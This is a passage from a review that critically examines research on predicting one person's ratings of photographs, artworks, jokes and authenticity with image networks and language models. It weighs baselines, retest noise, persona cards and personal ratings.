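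This is plausible, and it matters for applications because people mostly want help finding pictures they will love. But sorting the results by the person's actual rating makes any system that predicts higher scores look better on the top-rated pictures. A predictor that added half a point to every score would do better on pictures rated 5 and worse on many others. Higher predictions can't be the whole explanation here, because the overall error fell too. A more practical test would take the pictures with the highest predicted scores and count how many the person rated 5, since someone choosing pictures for Ana has only the predictions to use.

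### Other people, other models and the average

Abe and colleagues compared the system with several other predictors on the same photographs:

- Six language models released in 2024 and 2025 each received 12 of the person's ratings, for photographs in the same category as the one to predict.
- The item-mean baseline was the average rating from the other 29 participants.
- Each participant also predicted the ratings of five others, after studying their 255 ratings and a summary of their interview, with no time limit.
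- The retest was the person's own second rating, more than two weeks later.

The full system had the lowest average error and the human predictors had the highest. The item-mean baseline did worse than most of the AI predictors. The appendix also counts how often each predictor beat the best of the five people who had predicted the same person:

| Predictor | Beat the best human predictor for |
|---|---|
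| Full system | 22 of 30 people |
| Image network alone | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 17 |
| GPT-5 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14 |
| The person's own retest | 14 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10 |
| Item mean | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 |

By this count, the interview and the invented features gave no advantage over the image network. Newer language models were not reliably better than older ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than its predecessor. The comparison is weak evidence about whether language models are worse than image networks at learning a person's taste, because the language models were given 12 ratings and the network was trained on 255.

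One important baseline is missing. A person's 255 ratings reveal whether they give higher or lower marks than other people, and a simple program could add that average deviation to the item mean:

predicted rating = item mean + person's average deviation

The image network could learn each person's rating habits in training, but the item-mean baseline had no access to them. Without the combined baseline, the results cannot show how much of the system's advantage over the item mean reflects taste in pictures and how much reflects those habits.

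### Do people judge others by their own taste?

The human predictors had far more information than anyone normally has about a stranger's taste, and they still did badly. Abe and colleagues argue that their own taste got in the way. For each photograph they calculated two quantities:

prediction error = predicted rating − target's rating

difference in taste = predictor's own rating − target's rating

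If people project their taste onto others, a predictor who likes a photograph more than the target does should overestimate the target's rating. The difference between the predictor's and target's own ratings correlated positively with the amount of overestimation for every pairing of predictor and target except one.

However, the formulas for prediction error and difference in taste both subtract the target's rating, and that alone produces a positive correlation between them. Suppose Ben gives 2 to a sunset that most people rate 4. Ana also rates it 4 and predicts that Ben will too. Her error and their difference in taste are both +2, as the theory of projection predicts. But Ana would have made the same error if she had ignored her own taste and guessed that Ben would agree with most people.

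The effect can be large. Suppose that Ana's prediction, Ana's own rating and Ben's rating have nothing in common beyond the item mean, and that their deviations from it are equally spread. The two quantities will still correlate at 0.5, even though Ana is not projecting her taste onto Ben. People may well project their taste onto others, but a positive correlation by itself is weak evidence that they do, because the arithmetic alone can produce one. One could test for projection by checking whether a prediction departs from the item mean in the same direction as the predictor's own rating.

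### Does a model know your taste better than your later self does?

Abe and colleagues report that the system predicted people's ratings more accurately than their own second ratings did, and that the image network alone did too. They take this to suggest that an AI system may capture a person's taste at a given moment better than that person's "own future self".

A model can predict a person's rating more accurately than her own second rating does, even with no information that she lacks, because a second rating is noisy. Suppose Ana's settled opinion of a photograph is 4, and on any day she is equally likely to rate it 3.5, 4 or 4.5. A model that always predicts 4 will be off by 0.33 points on average. Her own second rating will differ from her first by 0.44 points on average, because she sometimes rates high one day and low the next.

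The general argument takes two lines. Let V be the variance of the noise in one rating, and assume that the noise in two ratings is independent and equally spread:

perfect predictor's mean squared error = V

retest's mean squared difference = V + V = 2V

Taking square roots shows that two ratings of the same picture typically differ by √2 (about 1.41) times the error of a perfect predictor. This factor is exact for root-mean-square error. For mean absolute error, which Abe and colleagues use, it is exact if the noise follows a bell curve. Otherwise, it can be somewhat higher or lower (1.33 in Ana's case).

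An imperfect predictor can also beat the retest. If B is the mean squared error in its estimate of the person's settled opinions, its total squared error is V + B, so it beats the retest whenever B is smaller than V, the random variance in a single rating. Beating the retest is a much weaker achievement than knowing someone's taste better than they do.

For the system's error of 0.549 to match a perfect predictor's, the retest error would have to be about 0.78. A retest error between 0.55 and 0.78 would mean that the system beats the retest but falls short of a perfect predictor. If the retest error were 0.60, for example, a perfect predictor would have an error of about 0.42, so the system would have considerable room to improve.

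Two features of the experiment also made it harder for people's second ratings to match their first. The second ratings came from a different day, so any general shift in a person's mood or marking counted against the person. It didn't count against the system, which learned from some of the person's first-session ratings and predicted others from the same session. Participants also began the second session by studying the tastes of five strangers and predicting their ratings, which may have changed how they then looked at the photographs.

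A fairer comparison would ask people to re-rate each picture several times and use the average. With k independent re-ratings, the factor falls from 1.41 to √(1 + 1/k), which is 1.22 for two re-ratings and 1.10 for five. If a model still won, the evidence in its favor would be much stronger, although its advantage could also come from a real change in the person's taste over those weeks.

People often give the same item different ratings on different occasions. In an experiment by Jasberg and Sizov, people rated film trailers several times. Only 35% always gave the same rating, about half used two different ratings, and 15% used three or more. When Jasberg and Sizov used these data to compare three artificial recommenders, one of which was perfect by construction, the perfect one did not always come first. Small differences between good predictors can therefore reverse when people rate the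 same items again, which is a reason for caution about a 2.3% improvement measured on 45 photographs per person.

### Personal ratings help more with art than with photographs

Ryu and Yanaka (2026), in *What Do Vision-Language Models Encode for Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment?*, address the question that the missing baseline leaves open. They calculated a separate rank correlation for each of 200 people who rated photographs in PARA and 200 who rated artworks in LAPIS. This measures how well the predictions put a person's pictures in the right order. Like the correlations in Higashi's reanalysis, it isn't affected by a person's habit of giving high marks. Ryu and Yanaka chose it because the usual measure, which pools everyone's ratings, rises if a model merely shifts all its predictions for a person up or down.

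They studied open vision-language models, which are language models that also process images. As an image passes through such a model, the model turns it into long lists of numbers before producing any text. Ryu and Yanaka took these internal numbers from a middle layer and fitted a weighted sum of them to 100 of a person's ratings. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of sum to the average ratings. They also tried ordinary prompts, with and without examples, and fine-tuning. These are the results for Qwen3-VL 4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 50 new pictures per person:

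| Method | Photographs | Artworks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with no examples | 0.570 | 0.176 |
| Prompt with 10 of the person's ratings | 0.197 | 0.221 |
| Fine-tuning on 100 of the person's ratings | 0.578 | 0.153 |
| Internal numbers fitted to average ratings | 0.603 | 0.420 |
| Internal numbers fitted to 100 of the person's ratings | 0.611 | 0.568 |

Knowing the person raised the score for photographs by 0.008, and the change ranged from −0.005 to +0.008 across the five models tested. For artworks, it raised the score by about 0.15 in every model. The score of 0.568 is close to what Higashi's small statistical model reached on LAPIS with the same number of ratings per person, though the two studies used different people and slightly different measures. One person in the dataset liked colorful, abstract works and disliked realistic portraits. The version fitted to average ratings gave high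 scores to finely detailed drawings, while the version fitted to this person's ratings matched their taste much better.

For photographs, the person's ratings did raise the same model's R², which here measures how close the predictions come to the actual ratings, from 0.06 to 0.36. The model therefore learned a great deal from a hundred ratings about how a person uses the scale, but very little about which photographs the person prefers. Abe and colleagues also used PARA photographs and measured the distance between predicted and actual ratings, so much of their system's advantage over the item mean may likewise come from learning how each person uses the scale.

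The main reason seems to be that PARA's raters mostly agree with the average, which leaves little individual taste to learn. Ryu and Yanaka repeated the test with the 50 raters whose ratings agreed least with the average. Fitting Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, to these people's own ratings raised the correlation from 0.422 to 0.463, still a far smaller gain than for artworks. Because there was only one dataset of each kind, the contrast could also reflect differences between the raters.

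Adding ten of a person's ratings to the prompt made predictions for photographs much worse, even though the same model's internal numbers contained enough information to predict well. So when a model in another study gives a poor answer in words, that doesn't prove it lacks the relevant information. The models given these prompts were small, though, and the larger ones that Abe and colleagues tested may handle examples better.

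General models also have an advantage when the type of picture changes. A specialized network trained on PARA slightly outperformed Qwen's internal numbers on photographs (0.620). On artworks, it reached only 0.206 even after further training on 100 of each person's ratings, while Qwen reached 0.568.

### Personalized predictions can serve some people badly

An average improvement can hide large differences between people. In *Correct for Whom?*, Goree, Khoo and Crandall (2023) studied these differences by showing 165 people pairs of photographs from AADB and asking which one they enjoyed more. People could also answer that they enjoyed both or neither, or that the two were too different to compare. Each person judged 20 pairs that everyone saw, which were used to train the personalized models, and 80 pairs that nobody else saw.

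The study grew out of a dispute in philosophy. Immanuel Kant held that when we call something beautiful, we claim that everyone should agree, and that people disagree because personal interests distort their judgment. Researchers in image aesthetics reason similarly when they treat the average rating as a picture's true quality and individual differences as departures from it. Feminist philosophers object that supposedly universal standards of taste tend to be those of the people with the most cultural authority. If Kant is right, as Goree and colleagues interpret him, average scores should predict everyone's ratings about equally well, and facts about the person and the picture should explain the exceptions. If the feminist philosophers are right, the scores should fit some people better than others, in ways that those facts cannot predict.

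AADB's average scores predicted people's answers correctly 43% of the time, compared with 33% for a random guess among the three possible outcomes. Accuracy ranged from 29% for one person to 58% for another, and Goree and colleagues conclude that the scores represent some people's taste significantly better than others'. Age, gender, education and similar facts did not explain whose answers agreed with the scores.

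The range is weaker evidence than it appears. With only 80 pairs per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 5.5 percentage points, even if the scores suited everyone equally well. Among 165 people, that is enough to spread the results from roughly 28% to 57%, almost exactly the range observed. Goree and colleagues also derived new average scores from their participants' choices, which correlated at only 0.27 with the original ones. But each photograph appeared in only about three of the unique comparisons, so the new scores were very noisy. They also measured how much people enjoyed a picture, whereas the original scores rated its aesthetic quality.

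Goree and colleagues' finding about personalization is much firmer. They fitted the two-part model of Ren and colleagues to each person's answers on the 20 shared pairs. Average accuracy did not change significantly, but the standard deviation between people doubled, from 6.5 to 12.9 percentage points, which is too wide a spread to be due to luck. Predictions became much better for some people and much worse for others. A person's accuracy after personalization did not correlate with their accuracy before it, so personalization tended to help people whose choices the original model had predicted poorly and hurt those whose choices it had predicted well. Goree and colleagues suspect that the outcome depends on whether the 20 training pairs resemble the test pairs and whether the model's list of visual attributes describes the person's taste.

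This was an older model with very little data about each person. Later systems that learn from more ratings may harm accuracy less, but the interview system of Abe and colleagues still made less accurate predictions than the plain image network for nine of its 30 participants.

Goree and colleagues recommend evaluating personalized models through studies with specific groups of users, rather than by their scores on benchmark datasets such as AADB. The people who rated a dataset may differ from those who will use the model, and a model that handles disagreements within one group may fail on those within another. In a later paper, *Human-Centered Evaluation of Aesthetic Quality Assessment Models Using a Smartphone Camera Application*, Goree, Domingo and Crandall (2025) also recommend starting such studies before researchers have settled on a formal definition of the task.

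Benchmarks are worth keeping because shared datasets let researchers compare methods on the same people and pictures. Ryu and Yanaka needed two such datasets to show that personal ratings help with art but hardly at all with photographs. Benchmarks would be more informative if researchers reported not only the average but also how many people got worse predictions from each method, and how much worse.

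## Can a model predict what one person will find funny or authentic?

Researchers have tested individual taste in jokes much less than individual taste in pictures. Most experiments on language models and humor measure how well a model predicts what a crowd finds funny, and one recent experiment measures how well a model predicts another model's choices. A model could do well at either task and still fail to predict what a particular person will laugh at. The clearest evidence about individuals comes from a 2019 study of humor in single words. No one seems to have tested whether a model can predict which works, messages or people an individual will find authentic, meaning genuine.

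### Predicting what a crowd finds funny

In *Crowd Score*, Góes, Zhou and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 judge 52 jokes as four people, each of whom enjoyed one type of humor: affiliative (friendly), self-enhancing, aggressive or self-defeating. A joke's score was the number of these voters who called it funny. Jokes that people had rated higher tended to score higher. But the voters did not represent real people, so the result doesn't show that people who enjoy aggressive humor would vote as the aggressive voter did. There is reason to doubt that they would, because none of the six language models Münker tested in *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation* reproduced the four types as distinct traits when answering a questionnaire designed to measure them.

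*Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (Sakabe, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' ratings with people's in oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which players give a funny answer to a topic such as "a taxi driver who has awakened." The study collected eight answers to each of 200 topics, some by people and some by language models. Four people rated each answer from 0 to 4, and three language models used the same scale. The rank correlation between a model's funniness ratings and people's was 0.17 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.22 for GPT-4.1 and 0.27 for Claude Sonnet 4.

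Noise in the human ratings explains only part of this weakness. If single ratings agree at about 0.15, as in the collections of funny texts described earlier, the average of four ratings has a reliability of 0.41. A perfect predictor of the consensus would correlate with that average at about 0.64. The actual maximum is probably higher, because the eight answers included some deliberately bad ones that people could easily agree on.

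The average ratings show where the models went wrong:

| Answer | People | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most votes on the original website | 2.56 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 2.78 |
| Average votes | 1.91 | 2.60 | 3.30 | 2.61 |
| Fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.46 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| A popular answer to a different topic | 0.68 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

People found the irrelevant answers unfunny, but Gemini rated them about as highly as the best answers. The models did give low ratings to deliberately serious answers, so they were much better at separating jokes from serious answers than at separating good jokes from bad ones.

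### A card game with one player per round

In *Cards Against LLMs*, Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which players complete a sentence on one card with a rude or absurd phrase from another. In the online version they studied, a player gets a prompt card and picks the funniest of ten answer cards. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, played 4,947 of the same rounds twice, with the answers in a different order each time.

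The five models picked the player's card 13% to 18% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. A simple program was right 19.1% of the time by ignoring the prompt and choosing the card with the highest win rate in other people's rounds. This program is the closest thing in the study to an item-mean baseline. It had the advantage of drawing on about 84,000 rounds of the game, while the models received no examples.

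Each round records one player's pick, so the models were in effect predicting individuals without any information about them. The low scores are hard to interpret without knowing how often two players would agree. Suppose that p1 is the share of players who would pick the first card, p2 the share who would pick the second, and so on. Then

best possible accuracy without knowing the player = the largest p

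chance that two players agree = p1² + p2² + … + p10²

Two players can never agree more often than a perfect crowd predictor would be right. If that predictor would be right only slightly more than 20% of the time, a model that is right 18% of the time might predict a player's pick about as well as another player does. Fettach and colleagues could not check this because they lacked different players' picks for the same cards.

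The researchers also found that pairs of models picked the same card in 21% to 45% of rounds, much more often than models matched players. They suggest that the models have converged on a shared sense of humor that differs from people's. But the gap alone is weak evidence for this. Players' picks reflect individual taste and mood, which limits how often any predictor can match them. Two models can match each other more often if their choices are fairly stable.

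The content of the picks is better evidence. For four of the five models, 31% to 40% of picks involved bodily humor, compared with 21% for players. All five models chose cards about politics or identity less often than players did. Some of the agreement came from the models' tendency to favor certain positions in the list, rather than from humor. Grok 4, for instance, favored the last card.

### Models trained on people's choices do better

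Training on human choices can make a model much better at predicting what an audience will find funny. In *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026) describe a system that came first in the English and Chinese parts of a joke-writing competition. It generates many jokes and selects the one that its model of the audience ranks highest. To build the audience model, they had a language model describe how the jokes in each training pair differed, then condensed thousands of these descriptions into 17 features, such as having a clear punchline. The language model compares two new jokes on each feature, and a regression trained on people's choices weights the results.

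The audience model identified the preferred joke 83% of the time for Reddit votes, 64% for paid raters and 77% for visitors to a website that compares AI-written jokes. Guessing would be right half the time. When Tikhonov and Ivanov trained the model on one group's preferences and tested it on another's, accuracy ranged from 51% to 72%. Much of what it had learned therefore applied only to one dataset, though the datasets differed in their jokes as well as their audiences. Tikhonov and Ivanov did not try to model individuals. The website's visitors averaged only six or seven comparisons per session, which would be little data for learning one person's taste.

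As a baseline, Tikhonov and Ivanov simply asked a language model which joke was better, and it agreed with people only 41%, 32% and 37% of the time on the three datasets. If the remaining answers were all real choices of the other joke, reversing every answer would have given 59%, 68% and 63%. For the paid raters, that would beat the trained model. They don't explain the result, but it shows that a predictor choosing between two options can gain a lot just by learning to reverse its answers.

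Training has also worked for cartoon captions. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) reached 82.4% accuracy on captions from the *New Yorker* contest, partly by training on human preferences. Telling a model to answer as a certain type of reader, such as a female lawyer, raised accuracy by about three percentage points at most.

Success with captions may not carry over to other kinds of humor. *Comedic Fool's Gold* (2026) describes a scorer that learned to rank new *New Yorker* captions. When it ranked conversational replies, its rankings correlated negatively with the laughter predicted by a separate audience model. This disagreement between two models doesn't prove that the caption scorer was wrong, but the researchers' own review of selected replies favored the audience model.

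*Who Laughs with Whom?* (2026) comes closer to predicting individual judgments by grouping voters with similar voting histories and estimating each group's preferences. This can show that audiences differ, but everyone in a group still gets the same prediction.

### Can one model predict another model's choices?

Winter and Lakhany (2026), in *Cross-Model Humor Preference Modeling with Cards Against Humanity*, tested whether Claude Opus 4.5 could predict which of two cards GPT-4o would find funnier. They used 11 prompt cards and 32 answer cards from the family edition of the game. They had both models judge the possible hands (a prompt and two answers) with the answers in both orders, and discarded those where a model's choice depended on the order. They then repeated the comparisons and kept the 244 hands on which the two models consistently chose opposite cards. They set aside 97 of these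 as examples and tested Claude on the other 147.

| Information given to Claude | Matched GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|
| None; choose the funnier card | 0.7% |
| Choose the card that an unnamed judge would prefer | 19.0% |
| The judge is GPT-4o | 25.9% |
| GPT-4o's choices on 97 other hands | 72.8% |
| The same choices with GPT-4o's explanations | 82.3% |

Winter and Lakhany interpret the rise as Claude setting aside its own preference and approximating GPT-4o's, though they don't claim that Claude represents GPT-4o as having a mind. Their design can't establish this interpretation, because on these hands GPT-4o always chooses the card that Claude would normally reject. A model that learned only to reverse its own choice would score about 99% without any information about what GPT-4o finds funny.

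The results from the two instructions without examples are even weaker evidence. If Claude had picked at random on a share q of the hands and kept its usual choice on the rest, its accuracy would be about q/2. Picking at random on 38% of the hands would give 19%, and on 52% would give 26%. Any instruction that made Claude less certain of its own choice could therefore have produced these scores.

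Accuracies of 72.8% and 82.3% are too high for random choice, but Claude could have reached them by reversing some of its own choices. The 97 examples were also hands on which the models disagreed, so they all fit the rule "pick the card you find less funny." Claude did not follow that rule consistently, or it would have scored higher. It may have learned something about GPT-4o's choices, reversed some of its own, or both. The explanations raised accuracy by almost ten points, perhaps because they showed how GPT-4o chose, encouraged more reversals, or both.

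Winter and Lakhany do not control for the possibility that Claude just reverses its own choices. The simplest control would add hands on which Claude and GPT-4o agree. Claude would keep its own choice on those hands if it had learned GPT-4o's preferences, but would get them wrong if it were only reversing itself. Another control would give Claude choices and explanations from a different judge. Winter and Lakhany propose testing several judges in future work, which would show whether Claude's predictions change with the judge.

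Even if the control succeeded, Claude could have learned only which particular cards GPT-4o tends to choose, which would not help with new jokes. The 97 examples contain 194 answer cards drawn from a set of only 32, so each card appears about six times on average. GPT-4o was also unusually easy to predict because the researchers had removed every hand on which its choice was unstable, whereas people's reactions to jokes are much noisier.

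### Matching people to the words they find funny

In *Humor in Word Embeddings*, Gultchin, Patterson and colleagues (2019) ran a test that isolates individual taste unusually well. They used word embeddings, a forerunner of today's language models. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers learned from large amounts of text, and words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers.

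Gultchin and colleagues collected 216 words and short phrases that people tend to find funny, such as "gobbledegook" and "nincompoops." Each of 1,678 Americans saw all 216 in groups of six and chose the funniest in each group, then narrowed down those 36 choices in the same way until one remained. The researchers represented each person's sense of humor as the average of the numbers for the other 35 words that person had chosen.

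The test takes two people and the word that each found funniest. Neither person may have chosen the other's favorite, even in the first round. A program must then work out which favorite belongs to whom. If r1 and r2 are the two people's averages, and v1 and v2 are the numbers for their favorite words, the program makes the correct match when

(r1 − r2) · (v1 − v2) > 0

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The difference between the people must point in roughly the same direction as the difference between their favorite words.

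How funny each word is on average doesn't help identify the correct match, because both possible matches assign the same two words to the same two people. A person's rating habits don't help either, because everyone chose exactly 36 words. The item mean and the person signal therefore both score 50%, and any higher score must come from how people differ in what they find funny.

The program made the correct match 68.2% of the time. It was correct 65.0% of the time when given only five of each person's favorite words instead of 35, and 78.1% of the time for pairs of people whose 35 words did not overlap. It used no ratings of the two words being matched, so it could have made the same predictions for words that nobody had rated. Higashi's text summaries, by contrast, failed to predict individual reactions to new jokes.

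These percentages overstate how well the method would predict an ordinary rating. The test uses only each person's single favorite word and only pairs of people who rejected each other's favorites, about 60% of all pairs. Each person also made all their choices for the 216 words in one task, so a passing mood could have influenced both the 35 words and the favorite. The study shows that text alone can carry information about a person's taste in humor, but it doesn't show how much this would help with jokes, because a single word has no setup, timing or punchline.

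Taste in funny words was also related to who the person was, whereas taste in art was not in Higashi's reanalysis. When Gultchin and colleagues grouped people only by the words they chose, women made up 70% of one group and 35% of another, compared with 53% overall.

### Personalized humor detection has not isolated taste

*From Generalized Laughter to Personalized Chuckles* (Bielaniewicz and Kazienko, 2023) reports on neural networks trained to predict whether a particular person would call a text funny. The training and test data came from five datasets that record who gave each label, including Spanish tweets, edited news headlines and Polish comments. The networks were tested only on texts they hadn't seen in training. The paper reports improvements of up to about 35 points in macro F1, a score that weights the funny and unfunny categories equally.

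That improvement is the difference between a personalized network trained on all five datasets and the same network trained on one, so it mainly measures the benefit of more varied data. It does not measure the value of knowing the person. The largest gain came from the headlines dataset, which lists only five raters.

One of the best networks represented each person with a single number calculated from their past labels. That number can reflect how readily someone calls things funny, but very little about which jokes they prefer. The study also doesn't include the baseline that combines the item mean with the person's average.

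Other studies test related abilities but don't answer this question. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes a competition in which systems predicted how one rater would label irony or sarcasm, given that rater's earlier labels. But a person can recognize sarcasm without finding it funny. *SimBench* (2025) includes 136 jokes from Jester, but it tests whether a model can predict the distribution of a whole group's ratings. A model could do that perfectly without being able to predict which person gave which rating. *LikeBench* (2025) grades how well a chatbot's humor fits a user, not how well the chatbot predicts that user's ratings.

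### What a convincing test with jokes would need

No published study appears to combine everything needed to settle the question. Such a study would have a current language model use some of a person's earlier ratings to predict how they would rate jokes the model had not encountered. It would compare those predictions with each joke's mean rating plus the person's average deviation from the mean, and with collaborative filtering where other people had rated the jokes. It would also repeat the predictions using a stranger's earlier ratings instead of the person's own, and ask people to rate the same jokes again to measure how consistent they are.

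Much of the data already exists. In *Don't Take it Personally* (2022), 1,821 people each rated an average of 111 texts. About 20 people rated each text, enough for a reasonable estimate of its average rating, although some of the texts were not jokes. *CleanComedy* (2024) published individual ratings of 1,000 jokes in each of two languages, partly to support research on personalized humor. Only five people rated each joke, however, so the average ratings are noisy.

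The card-game logs could also support such a test. About half of the rounds that Fettach and colleagues sampled have a player identifier, and these rounds come from 824 players. To keep their simple baselines fair, they removed these players' other rounds from the training data. Their reported totals imply that they removed at least 18,000 rounds, an average of more than 20 per player. A model could use a player's earlier picks to predict the next one.

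These collections do not appear to include judgments of the same jokes by the same people more than once, so they could show that a model beats the item mean, but not how close it comes to the limit set by each person's own consistency.

The test would also have to be large enough to detect a small effect. An experiment with 30 participants, like the photograph study by Abe and colleagues, could easily miss a gain as small as those in Higashi's reanalysis of jokes.

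### Authenticity has several meanings and no individual predictions

A person can seem authentic by acting in line with their values. A message can seem authentic by sounding like its supposed author, and a poem by seeming to express a human experience. Researchers have studied all three, but none of the studies below predicts one person's judgments of authenticity.

*How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) defines a person's authenticity as consistency between values, self-knowledge and behavior in relationships. The researchers used authenticity as a trait to build fictional personas, and the models rated social attraction. The study therefore doesn't show whether a model can predict who a particular person will find authentic.

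*Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) comes closer to answering this question. People rated whether AI-written posts sounded like them on a five-point scale, with answers such as "Definitely not me." Posts by Gemini and Llama averaged 3.95, and those by DeepSeek and GPT-4o about 3.7. The researchers compared these averages with automatic measures of similarity to real posts, and no single measure reliably tracked people's judgments. The averages show which models imitated people best overall, but the researchers did not try to predict which posts a particular person would accept as their own.

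Predicting whether people will find imitations of themselves authentic would need a different baseline. Only Ana can say whether a post imitating her sounds to her like her own writing, and Ben's view of whether it sounds like Ana is a different judgment, so the post has no average rating across people to compare with. A predictor would instead have to beat the average rating Ana gives to imitations of her, adjusted for how convincing each AI system's posts usually are.

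For creative works, people's beliefs about the author make prediction harder. *Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026) reports that people gave higher ratings to haiku they believed a human had written. Their ratings were more closely linked to this belief than to who had actually written the poem. People may like a poem more because they think a human wrote it, or they may assume a human wrote it because they like it. Two people could therefore judge the same haiku differently because they disagree about who wrote it.

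A test of whether a model can predict what one person finds authentic should therefore record who or what that person thinks made each work, as well as how genuine the work seems to them. Otherwise, a model that had only learned that Ana suspects AI wrote everything she reads could appear to understand her taste in poetry.

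## Which helps more, a description of the person or a few of their own ratings?

In direct comparisons, a few of a person's own ratings have helped more than a description of the person. But much of the benefit seems to come from learning how the person uses the rating scale, and few of these studies compared their predictions with each item's average rating.

### The same model with and without a profile

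In *Agreement Is Not Fidelity*, Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad tested whether a profile helps a model predict how a real person rates a picture. For each rater in the PARA, EVA and LAPIS datasets, they wrote a "persona card" using only what the dataset records about that person. A PARA card lists age range, gender, education, experience with art and photography, and scores on five personality traits. A LAPIS card includes nationality and interest in art. For each of about 279,000 human ratings, they gave the picture and the rater's card to Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, and asked it to answer in character with a rating and a one-sentence comment.

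As a control, the model also predicted the same people's ratings without a card, when it was told to answer as a typical viewer would. If the cards contain useful information about individuals, the predictions with cards should come closer to each person's ratings.

Comparing the raw answers would have been misleading. Most were too high, and the model gave a single score in 34% to 56% of them, while people did so in 5% to 30% of theirs. Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad therefore calibrated both sets of answers by replacing each score with roughly what people gave when the model gave that score. If people averaged 6 when the model answered 8, every 8 became a 6. They worked out these corrections on half of the pictures and applied them to the other half.

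These are the errors on single ratings after calibration, with every scale converted to run from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | With the rater's card | Without a card |
|---|---|---|
| PARA (photographs) | 0.126 | 0.122 |
| EVA (photographs) | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| LAPIS (paintings) | 0.212 | 0.216 |

The cards made predictions slightly worse for photographs and slightly better for paintings. On PARA's 1 to 5 scale, the difference was less than 0.02 points. For example, a rater gave one EVA photograph 1 out of 10, and the model gave it 8 with every card.

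The version without cards is easier to beat than the item mean, because it uses the model's estimate of a typical viewer's ratings. After calibration, that estimate still differed from the pictures' real average ratings by 0.06 to 0.08. The cards therefore gave almost no advantage even over an imperfect estimate of the item mean.

### How much could any program learn from these profiles?

The model might have used the cards badly. To check how much information the cards contained, Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad left out the language model and fitted linear regressions to the human ratings. The regressions used a rater's profile to predict their deviations, and were tested only on raters left out of the fitting. For comparison, a second method used the rater's average deviation on other pictures to predict each deviation.

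| Dataset | Full profile | Best single fact | Rater's own other ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARA | −1.5% | 0.4% (age) | 18% |
| EVA | −3.4% | none | 31% |
| LAPIS | −0.9% | 1.8% (interest in art) | 19% |

The figures are shares of the variance in deviations. A negative share means that the regression was less accurate than predicting the same number for everybody. This can happen when a regression learns coincidences. If the few Turkish raters in the training data happen to be harsh, it will predict that the next Turkish rater is harsh too. Such coincidences are common because the datasets contain hundreds of thousands of ratings but only hundreds of raters.

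The regressions predict one number per rater, so they can only detect whether people with a certain profile rate everything higher or lower. They would miss a pattern such as older viewers preferring landscapes. The results for groups of viewers give some evidence on such patterns. LAPIS raters with a strong interest in art gave higher ratings than others, and the model with cards reproduced this difference fairly well. Its predicted gaps between interest groups matched the real gaps at 0.23, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But the match fell to 0.03 after Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad subtracted the average gap between each pair of groups, leaving only the variation from painting to painting. The model had captured art lovers' tendency to rate paintings higher, but almost nothing about which paintings they prefer. The real gaps varied too unreliably between paintings to show that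 there was much more to capture.

On EVA, the model got the differences between raters backwards. It gave higher ratings when the card described an older or more experienced photographer, while the harshest real raters were aged 21 to 25 or were amateur photographers. Even though its ratings were wrong in this way, its comments sounded enough like the person on the card that a simple program could often infer that person's photographic experience from the wording.

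The experiment tested only one model, with seven billion weights, which is small by current standards. The model always gave its most likely answer (greedy decoding), so a card that made a 6 more likely without making it the top answer had no visible effect. The prompts with and without cards also differed in more than the card, and the prompts for paintings differed from those for photographs, so the small gain on paintings may have come from the wording.

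### Do larger models use profiles better?

*AesBiasBench* (Li, Po and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models that process images, including GPT-4o. Larger models matched human preferences more closely and showed weaker stereotypes. But giving the models facts about a person's identity often made their biases worse, especially in judgments of emotion.

GPT-4o was also tested on emotional images. In the original human study, each participant rated 225 photographs from 1 to 7 for either the pleasantness (valence) or the intensity (arousal) of the feeling they evoked. Ashcraft, Norman-Tenazas and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic Prompting Fails to Bridge the Individual Variability Gap*, had GPT-4o impersonate 78 of these participants. Each prompt included an invented name and the person's real age, gender, race, education, income and political leaning.

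GPT-4o's ratings, averaged over people, correlated at 0.8 with the human ratings. When it simulated a particular person, its ratings typically correlated with that person's at 0.71 for valence and 0.44 for arousal. The simulated participants also resembled one another much more than the real ones did.

The lower correlations with individuals and the high figure for valence don't show whether the demographic facts helped. Even the item mean would correlate less well with individuals than with the group, and the figure for valence could be high without the facts because most people agree that a puppy is more pleasant than a car crash. Ashcraft and colleagues also collected GPT-4o's ratings without the facts, but they used them to measure how much the simulated people varied, which was slightly more with the facts. They don't report whether the facts made the predictions more accurate, or whether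 the predictions were more accurate than the item mean.

### Training on profiles did not help with new people

A model might need training to connect profiles with judgments. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. They rated how intimate, offensive, polite or positive a text was, or whether a chatbot conversation was safe. People disagree about these qualities for reasons similar to those behind their disagreements about beauty and humor.

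The researchers trained versions of the model that differed in what they received with each text:

- the text alone
- the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education
- the text with an arbitrary number identifying the rater
- the text with both the number and the demographic facts

During training, the model can associate a person's identifying number, which is meaningless by itself, with that person's ratings. The third version therefore in effect learns from the person's own judgments.

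In the first test, the versions predicted how familiar raters would judge new texts. Demographic facts improved the predictions somewhat, and the identifying number improved them much more. Adding the facts to the number made little difference. In the second test, the raters were new to the model, and neither the facts nor the number meaningfully improved on the text alone. The number could not have helped, because the model had never encountered it, but the facts could have.

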